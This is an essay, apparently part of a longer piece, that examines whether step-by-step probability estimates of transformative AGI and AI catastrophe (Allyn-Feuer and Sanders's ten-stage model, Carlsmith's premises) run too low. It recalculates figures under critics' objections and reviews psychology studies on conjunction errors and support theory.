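To reach 10%, the same reader would also have to raise the probabilities for running costs to 70%, robots to 80%, and chips and power to 70%, which gives 10.6%. Cheap inference and heavy investment in data centres make the figures for running costs and for chips and power plausible. The 80% for robots is the hardest to justify from what robots can do in 2026. With the paper's 60% for robots, the result falls to 8%.

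## Does the ten-stage estimate come out too low?

The first five stages in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate multiply to about 1.1%, and the five derailment stages to 38%. Even if a critic showed that nothing will derail AI before 2043, the estimate would rise only from 0.4% to 1.1%. To raise it to 5% or 10%, a critic would have to show that the software and hardware stages deserve higher probabilities.

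Readers raised many objections when the paper appeared on the EA Forum in 2023. Sanders answered most of them and accepted several.

### Do the software and hardware stages succeed together?

Critics argued that better algorithms, cheaper inference and larger chip production are all parts of one trend, because capable AI attracts money for chips and research, which then improve the AI. Sanders agreed that these stages are "massively correlated", but said the paper already allows for this by raising its estimate for chips, which would otherwise be much lower than 46%, and its estimates of the risks of regulation and war.

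Even if he is wrong and all five software and hardware figures are unconditional, their joint probability can't exceed the lowest of them, 16%. With the derailment figures unchanged, correlation could raise the estimate to at most 6%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation of the 16% gives some idea of how far they assumed the earlier stages had been achieved. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. They then assign a 10% probability to each of ten levels of computing power that an AGI might need, from 10^16 operations a second or less to 10^25 or more. For chips, they give a 50% probability to a tenfold improvement in computation per dollar and 40% to a hundredfold one, with small probabilities for better and worse results. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of about 16%.

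If the first stage is true, the ten levels aren't equally likely, because that stage requires algorithms that work with realistic amounts of computing power. An AGI that needed 10^25 operations a second would cost $250 million an hour to run, even on chips a hundred times better than those of 2023. If the first stage rules out the three highest levels, the probability of low running costs rises from 16% to about 23%, and the final estimate rises to 0.57%.

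The chip improvements also look much like an ordinary forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computation per dollar has been growing by about 27% a year, which gives a 38-fold improvement over 15 years, well inside their range of 10 to 100. They expect progress to slow otherwise, so assuming that the trend continues is somewhat optimistic, but it is a modest assumption for a world that is about to automate most human work.

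The 46% for chip production is easier to defend. In almost every combination that meets the $25 limit, an artificial worker's computing costs at most $2.50 an hour, which is the paper's hourly price for one chip. If chips improve mainly by getting faster, a billion workers would need about a billion chips. Manufacturers cut about 60 large chips from each silicon disc, or wafer, so they would need about 17 million wafers. The paper says that making 100,000 wafers would be easy and making a billion would be nearly impossible. Seventeen million is about 170 times the first number and a sixtieth of the second, so a probability near 50% is reasonable for someone who assumes low running costs.

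### How much computing power does the brain use?

One commenter pointed out that the estimate depends heavily on its figure for the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's figure, for example, is far lower, at 10^15 operations a second. The commenter guessed that allowing for uncertainty about the figure would double or triple the probability of low running costs.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose a much higher figure for two reasons. In one experiment, it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single biological neuron. They also count about 100 steps a second instead of one, arguing that the process that determines whether a neuron fires is computation too, not just the firing.

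Another critic compared the paper's figure with self-driving cars, which use about 10^14 operations a second. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, the figure implies that it needs at least 10^19, or 100,000 times as much. Sanders called this an excellent argument but resisted changing his estimate. He said the cars of 2023 still learned much more slowly than people and coped badly with unfamiliar roads, and that the abilities they lacked might take a lot of computation.

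This is a fair reply, but the gap it would have to explain is very large. Sanders also said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat, and that lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. Adding the full 20 points, for 36%, would make the final estimate 0.9%. Centring the same ten levels on 10^15 to 10^16 would give about 66% for this stage and 1.6% overall.

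### Does slow learning deserve its own stage?

The paper cites the slow progress of self-driving cars, which companies had repeatedly promised within a few years, as evidence that algorithms are missing. Sanders also used the cars to defend the 40% probability for the second stage, faster-than-human learning. A critic objected that missing algorithms would explain the delay even if slow learning were not a separate problem. If a forecaster assumes the algorithms have been found, the cars' history is much weaker evidence about the second stage.

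Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also give a low figure because practice takes time. Critics replied that developers could run 10,000 copies at once, and that this would only have to shorten training tenfold. Even 10,000 hour-long rounds of practice, run one after another, would take just over a year.

Sanders doubted that this would work for every job. Companies rarely appoint a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever the person is, and he struggled to imagine an AI learning to teach swimming by practising on thousands of children. He agreed that learning would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed in 2023, but it would become one if AGI arrived in 2038 and had only a few years to learn nearly every human task.

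The probability for this stage should therefore depend on when the algorithms are likely to arrive, and 40% seems too low unless they arrive late. Sanders said he was open to a higher figure, while his co-author was more pessimistic. Raising the stage's probability to 70% makes the final estimate 0.7%, and raising it to 100% makes it 1.0%.

### Could earlier AI speed up the later stages?

The most important disagreement is about AI that can do research. Critics asked why such systems would not quickly find better algorithms, design cheaper chips and improve robots, long before AI met the paper's full definition of AGI. One critic considered the automation of research among the most important questions in forecasting AGI. Sanders agreed that they probably disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself, and that someone who expected fast improvement would find his conditional probabilities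 too low and too independent.

He expected AI to speed up research without causing an explosion. If AI did half the work at OpenAI, the roughly 400 employees he thought it had could do the work of 800. Progress would then depend on whatever AI still did badly. He also pointed out that millions of intelligent people don't work on AI because nobody pays them to. Even with free labour, researchers would need chips for their experiments.

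Sanders illustrated this by supposing that AI research depends equally on labour and capital, such as chips. The standard economic formula for that case makes output proportional to the square root of the product of labour and capital, so quadrupling labour with the same number of chips only doubles output. He thought this might not matter much in the long run.

But a doubling matters a great deal to a forecast with a 20-year deadline, because ten years of research at twice the speed would achieve what otherwise takes 20. Sanders guessed, without much thought, that the probability of transformative AGI by 2053 would be about 3%. If AI doubled the speed of progress for the decade before 2043, the world might by then have reached the point he expected for 2053, and his guess would support a figure closer to 3% than to 0.4%.

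That probably overstates the effect, because factories take years to build even after the research is finished, and the paper's figures already include some help from AI. Still, a fairly ordinary speedup could make the estimate several times higher, even without a sudden leap to superintelligence.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cite a 2016 survey in which AI researchers expected automating AI research to take longer than automating all human tasks. They say this result, if taken seriously, counts against AI rapidly improving itself. But AI research is one of those tasks, so the answers contradict each other and are poor evidence for either side.

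### Do derailments come before or after the other stages?

A critic objected that, given the order of the stages, a 62% chance of derailment seemed far too high. According to the paper, the world has only about a 1% chance of completing the first five stages by 2043. If it does complete them, it will probably do so near the deadline, leaving little time for a war or pandemic to interfere.

Sanders replied that derailments come before the first five stages are complete, because once they are, transformative AGI exists and a war can't undo it. He meant the derailment figures to apply to worlds that would reach transformative AGI by 2043 if nothing stopped them.

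Let C be the claim that the world would complete the first five stages by 2043 without a derailment, and let N be the claim that no derailment happens. The chain rule allows either order:

P(C and N) = P(C) × P(N | C)

P(C and N) = P(N) × P(C | N).

Sanders's explanation fits the upper formula, with 1.1% for P(C) and 38% for P(N | C). It requires the first five figures to exclude any effect of wars, regulation and other derailments, and the last five to describe the risks in worlds that are otherwise on track.

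The lower formula starts with P(N), the chance that the world in general avoids such shocks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that being on track makes several of these shocks more likely, so P(N) should be higher than 38%. If it is 60%, P(C | N) has to be about 0.67% to give the same final answer. That is lower than 1.1% because, on their view, a peaceful and lightly regulated world is less likely to be close to transformative AGI. A forecaster who combined the 60% with the original 1.1% would get 0.64%, which is too high.

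The critic was considering a different claim, S, that the world really does complete the first five stages by 2043:

P(S and N) = P(S) × P(N | S).

If S is true, nothing prevented it, so P(N | S) must be close to 100%. The risk of war is already part of P(S). If the paper's 1.1% is an estimate of P(S), multiplying it by 38% counts derailment twice, and the correct answer is 1.1%. For the paper's calculation to be right, P(S) has to be 0.4%.

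Sanders's explanation makes the calculation consistent, but people can easily mix the two claims while estimating the stages. For example, if the 46% for chips already includes some of the risk of an invasion of Taiwan, part of the risk of war is counted twice. Full double counting would make the estimate too low by a factor of about 2.7, and partial double counting by less.

The critic also noticed that several of the derailment figures assume AGI already exists. In the paper's example, Russia might lash out after the United States invents AGI because Russia fears losing its export markets and military power. Sanders said that expensive AGI would probably exist for quite some time before transformative AGI, leaving room for such a war. That is coherent, but the extra danger then applies only to the years between the two, not the whole period from 2023.

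Sanders has a good argument in the other direction. If transformative AGI is likely to arrive only just before 2043, even a short delay will push it past the deadline. Derailment would be much less of a threat if it were easy enough to arrive in 2035.

### Are the derailment probabilities reasonable?

The same critic argued that Taiwan would matter less if the world had greatly expanded chip production. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the paper might rely too much on where factories were in 2023. But an invasion could still come before companies finished building factories elsewhere. Raising the probability of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 85% gives a final estimate of 0.49%.

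Another commenter questioned the figure for depressions. The paper assumes a 10% chance of a depression by 2043 and a 50% chance that it would delay AGI past that year. He thought perhaps one financial crisis in ten would do so, since investors would be especially reluctant to abandon a technology that was clearly approaching AGI. Using his one in ten for depressions raises the final estimate only from 0.40% to 0.42%.

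The derailments may also share causes. One reader argued that the First World War contributed to the Great Depression, which contributed to the Second World War. Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent. If the derailments always happened together, the chance of avoiding all five could be as high as 70%, which is the lowest of the chances of avoiding each one. The final estimate would then be 0.74%.

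A more serious problem is that the list contains only bad surprises. A critic suggested adding events that could put the world back on track to AGI, such as an international race to build it, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superintelligence, or an economic boom that pays for much more investment. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the final estimate rises to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3.3%. Sanders said the paper had not explicitly assigned any probability to these possibilities and that including them was very reasonable.

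The 14% isn't believable, because most worlds that are off track in this model are missing several things at once. Governments racing each other might pay for chip factories without producing good robots. The first five figures should already include some of the investment and AI-assisted research that the critic added. But the paper does treat surprises unevenly. Adding a combined 1% chance of good surprises that overcome every missing stage would more than triple the estimate, to 1.4%.

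### Which stages does the definition require?

The contest's definition requires training to be quick, but not faster than human learning for every skill. An AGI that appeared early enough could learn some jobs at a human pace and still meet the deadline. The second stage therefore raises a reasonable concern about time, but it is not a separate requirement.

The robot stage is harder to remove from the estimate. One commenter thought robots hardly mattered because an AI could simply hire people for physical work. Sanders replied that it would be silly to say AI had automated all work if the chief executive were an AI and everybody else still had to go to their jobs. He is right about this definition. Even so, leaving out robots would raise the estimate only to 0.67%.

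The requirement to make enormous numbers of chips depends on how Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the question. They take it to require large-scale use of AGI by 2043, because they think the contest's judges were mainly worried about AI doing huge amounts of economic work. But the definition is about what AI can learn to do and at what cost. If a smaller number of affordable systems is enough, the fifth stage is unnecessary and the estimate rises to 0.87%.

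Another reader went further, noting that the contest's organisers had said their real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI and had welcomed entries about related ideas. An expensive superhuman AI might pose that threat without robots or cheap inference. Removing those two stages gives about 4%, and removing chip production as well gives 9%. But these are probabilities of a different outcome from the one the paper estimates, so they don't show that its estimate is too low.

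Even when a stage is necessary in some form, how well it must go can depend on the other stages. Better algorithms can compensate for expensive chips, and a very capable AI could get more work out of clumsy robots. A critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average by calculating the chance that all five will be. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed, the correct answer is 50%, but this calculation gives about 3%.

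Sanders answered that the paper uses conditional probabilities, but that doesn't solve this problem. Multiplying conditional probabilities correctly gives the probability that all five numbers are above average, which is the wrong probability to calculate. The paper avoids this mistake within the running-cost stage by considering different combinations of chip improvements and computing needs. The objection is stronger for robots, because how good they need to be depends on the AI controlling them.

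### What happens when several figures change?

| Change | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40% |
| Running costs: 36% | 0.90% |
| Running costs: 66% | 1.6% |
| Faster-than-human learning not required | 1.0% |
| Robots not required | 0.67% |
| Mass chip production not required | 0.87% |
| No derailments | 1.1% |
| Neither faster learning nor mass chip production required | 2.2% |
| The same, with running costs at 36% | 4.9% |
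| The same, with running costs at 36% and no derailments | 13% |

A reader who makes several changes to the estimate assumes that the remaining figures stay the same. That assumption may be wrong if, for example, removing the need for mass production leaves more time for robots to improve.

Sanders was willing to consider changes that would raise the estimate noticeably. He considered probabilities above 60% for algorithms completely reasonable, was open to a higher figure for learning, and accepted that the estimated risk from Taiwan might be too high. If these changes mean 80% for algorithms, 60% for learning and 85% for avoiding a derailing war, then with a 36% probability for running costs, the final estimate is 2.2%.

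Feedback from AI research could also raise the figures for robots and chip production. Setting each to 75% gives an overall estimate of 4.5%. That is more than ten times the original estimate, but less than half the lowest probability on the contest's judging panel, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report as 10%. The panel's highest was about 45%.

### Is this a fallacy or a different view of AI?

Several critics called the paper an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Sanders knew about the fallacy before writing the paper, and he asked critics to say which probabilities were too low or which routes were missing.

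The argument came up again in a later forum discussion of AI 2027, which forecasts much faster progress. One participant mentioned the ten-stage paper as a similar exercise with a very different result, and another dismissed it as an example of the fallacy. A third objected that the paper explicitly estimates conditional probabilities. He thought the critic just disagreed with the figures and was speculating about why the authors had chosen them.

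The critic answered that calling probabilities conditional doesn't make them so. He thought 40% for fast learning and 16% for low running costs would be much more reasonable as unconditional figures, since people would use the new algorithms to speed up research on software and hardware. He suspected that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had started with their conclusion and worked backwards, but they say that the result surprised them and that they had been wrong until recently.

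Some of the disagreement comes from different views of AI. One commenter imagined a physically impossible computer that could perform 10^50 operations a second. He gave an 80% chance that, after some preliminary experiments, a system trained on it with the algorithms of 2023 would become AGI. Sanders put the chance of success on the first try at 0.0%, after rounding. Both were assuming the same computer, so the difference can't be explained by one of them failing to assume that an earlier stage was true.

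But the running-cost calculation gives the critic some support. It includes levels of computing power that the first stage should already have ruled out, which is a conditioning error regardless of one's views on AI. Correcting it raises the final estimate to only about 0.6%, so other disagreements must explain most of the gap between 0.4% and the judges' 10%.

One reader suggested that the estimate needed a margin of error because it combined so many uncertain figures. Sanders replied that the 0.4% already reflects his uncertainty. A probability doesn't need a margin of error, but this one includes only the uncertainty within his ten-stage model. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, and in that case would accept the panel's lowest figure, also 10%, their overall probability should be about 1.4%.

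## Evidence on whether step-by-step estimates run low

Critics have shown how multiplying several probabilities could give an answer that is too low, but not how often it does. Some evidence on this comes from a few people who multiplied their probabilities for Carlsmith's premises and also gave an overall estimate that differs from the product. The rest comes from psychological studies of how people judge combinations of events.

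### Products compared with direct estimates

Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall probabilities as well as separate ones for the premises, but most of the overall figures don't seem to be direct estimates. Ten reviewers answered enough of the six premises for their answers to be multiplied, including Wallace, who left out only the last. For nine of the ten, the overall figure is the product or very close to it. Levinstein's answers, for example, multiply to 11.4%, and his overall figure is 12%. These nine reviewers probably multiplied their answers and reported the result, so their overall figures can't be used to check whether multiplying premises gives low estimates.

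Kokotajlo is the exception, because his answers multiply to 44% but he put the risk at 65%. Garfinkel kept his product of 0.4% as his overall estimate, but said he would have predicted a couple of percent. A reader who commented on the reviews multiplied their own probabilities and got about 50%, but had expected something like 65% to 85%.

Some individual superforecasters also put the overall risk higher than the product of their answers on the six premises. One without expertise in AI gave the premises 60%, 95%, 50%, 50%, 20% and 98%, which multiply to 2.8%, but put the overall risk at 5%. One with AI expertise gave 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15% and 10%, which multiply to 0.4%, but put the overall risk at 15%.

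| Forecaster | Product | Direct or overall estimate | Estimate divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | about 2% | 5 |
| Reader of the reviews | about 50% | 65% to 85% | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Superforecaster without AI expertise | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Superforecaster with AI expertise | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |

The product is the lower figure in all five cases. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's product was also much lower than their intuition. But people whose two figures agree have little reason to mention it, so these examples don't show how common the gap is.

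Some of the gaps may also have nothing to do with multiplication. The last superforecaster's answers imply only a 4.1% chance that AI disempowers humanity by the route Carlsmith describes. Even if this were certain to be a catastrophe, the product would be far below 15%, so the forecaster may have been thinking of other routes. Kokotajlo raised his total partly because he believes the multiple-stage fallacy is real, so using that total as evidence for the fallacy would be circular.

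Fairly modest increases in the premises' probabilities would close the first two gaps. Kokotajlo's geometric mean per premise would have to rise from 87% to 93%, and Garfinkel's from 40% to 52%. Neither could easily tell by introspection whether his answers were wrong by that much.

Forecasters also disagree about whether to trust the step-by-step estimate or the direct one when the two differ. Kokotajlo sided with his direct estimate, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders decided that their intuition had been wrong. Both responses are coherent, and the gap alone doesn't show which is right.

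### The question put to the superforecasters

Good Judgment's questionnaire described the worry that forecasters may not condition enough on earlier premises, or may avoid extreme probabilities even when they are warranted. It then asked the superforecasters whether the product of their answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

The question asked for a direct estimate only of catastrophes in which all six premises are true. If a forecaster's direct estimate was higher than the product of their premise probabilities, routes that skip a premise couldn't explain the difference, so at least one of the probabilities had to be wrong.

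But the question included two reasons why the product might be too low and none why a direct estimate might be too high, which could encourage people to give a direct estimate above their product. The superforecasters also answered it after estimating the six premises, and someone who has just calculated 1% may find it hard to say what they would have guessed without the calculation. Even if their answers show that they are uneasy about their products, they can't show that the products are wrong.

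The superforecasters' median answers multiply to 0.2%, while their median overall estimate is 1%. This gap is even harder to interpret, because the product of the medians can be lower than the median overall estimate even if every forecaster multiplied correctly.

Averaging can also make the product of a forecaster's answers lower than their overall estimate. One superforecaster answered every question twice, once under each of two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged each pair of answers. The averaged answers multiply to about 0.005%, but the averaged overall estimate is 0.1%. This gap can arise without any mistake, because multiplying averages can give a lower figure than averaging products, as with Garfinkel's and Lifland's answers.

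### Carlsmith's three-premise version

Carlsmith checked his estimate by restating the argument in his appendix. The shorter version has three premises:

- APS systems will become possible and affordable to build by 2070 (65%).
- If so, practically aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
- If both are true, deployed misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

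The probabilities in the shorter version multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six premises, and Carlsmith rounds both to about 5%. If the extra premises had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher figure.

The three-premise estimate should have been at least slightly higher in any case. The three premises are true whenever all six are, and they also cover catastrophes that happen without strong incentives to build APS systems. Their combined probability therefore can't be lower than that of the six, so at least one of the figures is a little off. For example, given the other numbers in both versions, the last of the three premises should have a probability of at least 22.6%, but Carlsmith gave it 20%.

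The difference is too small to matter for the overall risk, but it shows how hard it is to keep two versions of an argument consistent, even when trying to. Carlsmith lowered the alignment figure from 40% to 35% because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives, and he thought misaligned systems would then be less likely to look attractive. The change was sensible, but he also had to work out how it affected the next premise.

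The positive versions in the appendix add no new estimate, because each probability in them is exactly 100% minus the original figure.

Agreement between the short and long versions is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't bias the estimate, because Carlsmith deliberately made his probabilities consistent. He thought it might be valuable to expand the argument into many more premises, to make conditions hidden in the existing ones explicit, but he didn't try it. A better test would be to give the short version to one group of readers and the long version to another, then compare their overall probabilities.

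### How people judge combinations of events

Ten years before Yudkowsky criticised Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination, his paper *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) described a series of experiments in which people made the opposite error, giving too high a probability to several things all being true.

The best-known study is by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 88 students to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked her being a bank teller and active in the feminist movement as more likely than her being a bank teller. It can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

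Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman avoids the problem that students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They told 125 students that a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times. The students could win $25 by choosing a sequence that then appeared in the rolls. The choices included RGRRR and GRGRRR, where G is green and R is red. The second sequence is the first with a green roll added at the front, so whenever the second appears, the first does too. Yet 65% of the students bet on the second, which has a larger share of greens and so looks more like what the die would produce.

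Experts made the same mistake about world events. At a congress on forecasting, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although its scenario was narrower. The invasion presumably made the break in relations easier to imagine.

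In a third kind of experiment, researchers asked business students who were about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. The students offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for cover on both flights, and $7.44 for cover on the whole trip. The average offer fell as the cover widened, but a separate group answered each version, so no student was asked to compare them.

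The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel's 1973 study of compound events is closer to a premise chain, because its events had known probabilities and no story attached. People could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had only a 48% chance of winning.

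Bar-Hillel also offered a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. The chance of winning was 52%, but most people preferred the single draw at 50%. Tversky and Kahneman attribute both results to people starting from the probability of one draw, 90% or 10%, and not adjusting it enough.

These experiments are a reason to distrust direct estimates, but whether those estimates are too high or too low depends on the structure of the risk. People who judge an AI catastrophe as a whole may rate it too likely if it requires six things to happen, and too unlikely if any one of many failures would be enough. Yudkowsky thinks one failure would be enough for human extinction, since any of several known dangers, or one that nobody has foreseen, could cause it. He also warns about detailed reassurances that depend on every step succeeding, such as a promise that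 an international commission will develop a dangerous technology first, stop others from getting it, and build a perfect defence.

### How a list of possibilities changes the answer

Other experiments show that people's probability estimates can change when they see an event divided into parts. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, with a branch for all other causes. Some people saw a version without several of the main branches. This group should have moved all the probability of the missing causes to the "other" branch, but they moved only a small part of it.

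Tversky and Derek Koehler later developed a general account of such results, called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description usually brings more reasons to mind. In one of their studies, students gave an average estimate of 58% for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

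A premise chain can have the same effect on the chance that nothing terrible happens. Carlsmith's six premises divide that outcome into six cases, according to which premise fails first.

| First premise to fail | Probability |
|---|---|
| Timelines | 35% |
| Incentives | 13% |
| Alignment difficulty | 31.2% |
| High-impact failures | 7.3% |
| Disempowerment | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe | 0.3% |

Someone who considers these cases one at a time has six chances to think of reasons for optimism. If support theory applies, that person will probably give a lower probability of catastrophe than someone who judges the question as a whole. This would happen even if the person understood conditional probability and was willing to give extreme figures.

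The longer list may give the more accurate estimate, since people who judge the risk directly may forget some of the ways humanity could avoid it, just as people who saw the shortened fault tree forgot about missing causes. Equally, listing reasons why people would fail to align AI would probably raise the estimate of catastrophe.

### How both errors can occur together

The experiments on conjunctions don't refute the claim that multiplied estimates run low, because they test a different task. People in those experiments judged the combined event in one step. A person who multiplies avoids the error that comes from judging it that way, but can still misjudge the individual stages.

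Suppose an outcome requires ten stages, each with a true conditional probability of 95%, so that its overall probability is 60%. Someone judging the outcome as a whole may stay too close to the 95% and say 75%, which is too high. If the same person estimates the stages one by one and gives each a cautious 85%, the product is 20%, which is too low.

Both errors increase the gap between the product and the direct estimate. When Garfinkel compares 0.4% with a couple of percent, he can't tell whether the gap comes from one error, the other, or both. This is the main reason the gaps in the AI estimates can't settle the dispute.

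Caution about individual stages can also make the product too high. If people's answers move towards 50%, they will underestimate very likely stages and overestimate very unlikely ones. Suppose six stages each have a true probability of 20%, and a forecaster gives each of them 35%. The correct product is 0.006%, but the forecaster's is 0.18%, nearly 30 times too high.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the argument. An estimate built from many near-certain stages will probably run low. One reader of the Carlsmith reviews pointed out that a critic could keep adding conditions, such as the universe not collapsing first. If a cautious forecaster gives ten of these 99% each, the estimate falls by about a tenth for no good reason. An estimate built from very unlikely stages will tend to run high, so no general correction works for both.

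In an EA Forum discussion of these estimates, one participant argued that errors in the steps are just as likely to make the final estimate too high as too low. For example, if each of Carlsmith's figures were double what it should be, the right answer would be 0.08%. Another participant agreed that such errors were possible, but was more worried about people splitting a plausible claim into steps and then being reluctant to sound confident about any of them. Which error is more common can't be worked out by arithmetic, because it depends on how people behave.

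### What a proper test would need

The right test compares step-by-step and direct estimates with the truth. MacGregor and Armstrong did this for quantities in an almanac, with mixed results. But they measured the size of the errors, and guesses about such quantities can be far too high as well as far too low. A probability can't exceed 100%, so a guess about a stage with a true probability of 98% can be at most 2 percentage points too high but up to 98 too low.

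Famous failures are a poor substitute for such a test. Critics remember Silver's 2% estimate because Trump won. If multiplied estimates of 2% are accurate, about 98% of the events they describe should not happen, but nobody collects those cases.

Hindsight makes this worse, because the stages of a surprising event look more likely once it has happened, and an old estimate can then seem more foolish than it was. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which Fischhoff gave students an account of a conflict in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then asked what outcome they would have predicted. Students who had been told how it ended gave that ending a much higher probability than students who hadn't. In a later experiment about a flood, telling one group to avoid this bias made no difference.

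A good study would choose its questions in advance and have the same people answer them both directly and in stages. Half of them should give the direct estimate first, because the first answer may influence the second. The questions should include likely and unlikely outcomes. For some questions, the researchers could divide the same outcome into three, six or ten stages and assign forecasters to these versions at random. If the longer versions gave lower overall estimates, that would show that the number of stages affects the estimate.

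Testing whether direct or step-by-step estimates are more accurate would take a lot of questions. Suppose forecasters give each event in a set a 10% chance when they judge it directly and a 5% chance when they multiply the probabilities of its steps. With 20 independent events, about two should happen if the direct estimates are right and about one if the products are right, and luck could easily hide the difference. With 400 events, the expected numbers are 40 and 20, which would be much easier to tell apart.

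Researchers could test for weak conditioning without waiting for the final outcomes. They would ask forecasters for the probability of a third stage assuming the first two happen, then ask again in the cases where those two do happen. A forecaster may reasonably change an answer in a particular case after learning how the early stages came about, but over many cases the increases and decreases should roughly cancel out. If the answers usually went up, the forecasters had been conditioning too weakly.

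Applying the results to AI would still be difficult. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out that forecasters of existential risk get very slow feedback on their accuracy and have few good short-term substitutes for the outcomes that matter. A study that finished within a few years would have to use events such as elections and product launches, which forecasters know much better than a world with APS systems. People may find the early stages of an AI forecast harder to imagine, which would make the bias larger than the study suggested.

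Correcting even a well-measured bias might change the two AI estimates only a little. A study might find, for example, that people typically put the probability of each stage 5% below the right value, saying 57% instead of 60%. Correcting every stage for this would raise Carlsmith's original estimate from 5.1% to 7.0%, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's from 0.40% to 0.67%.
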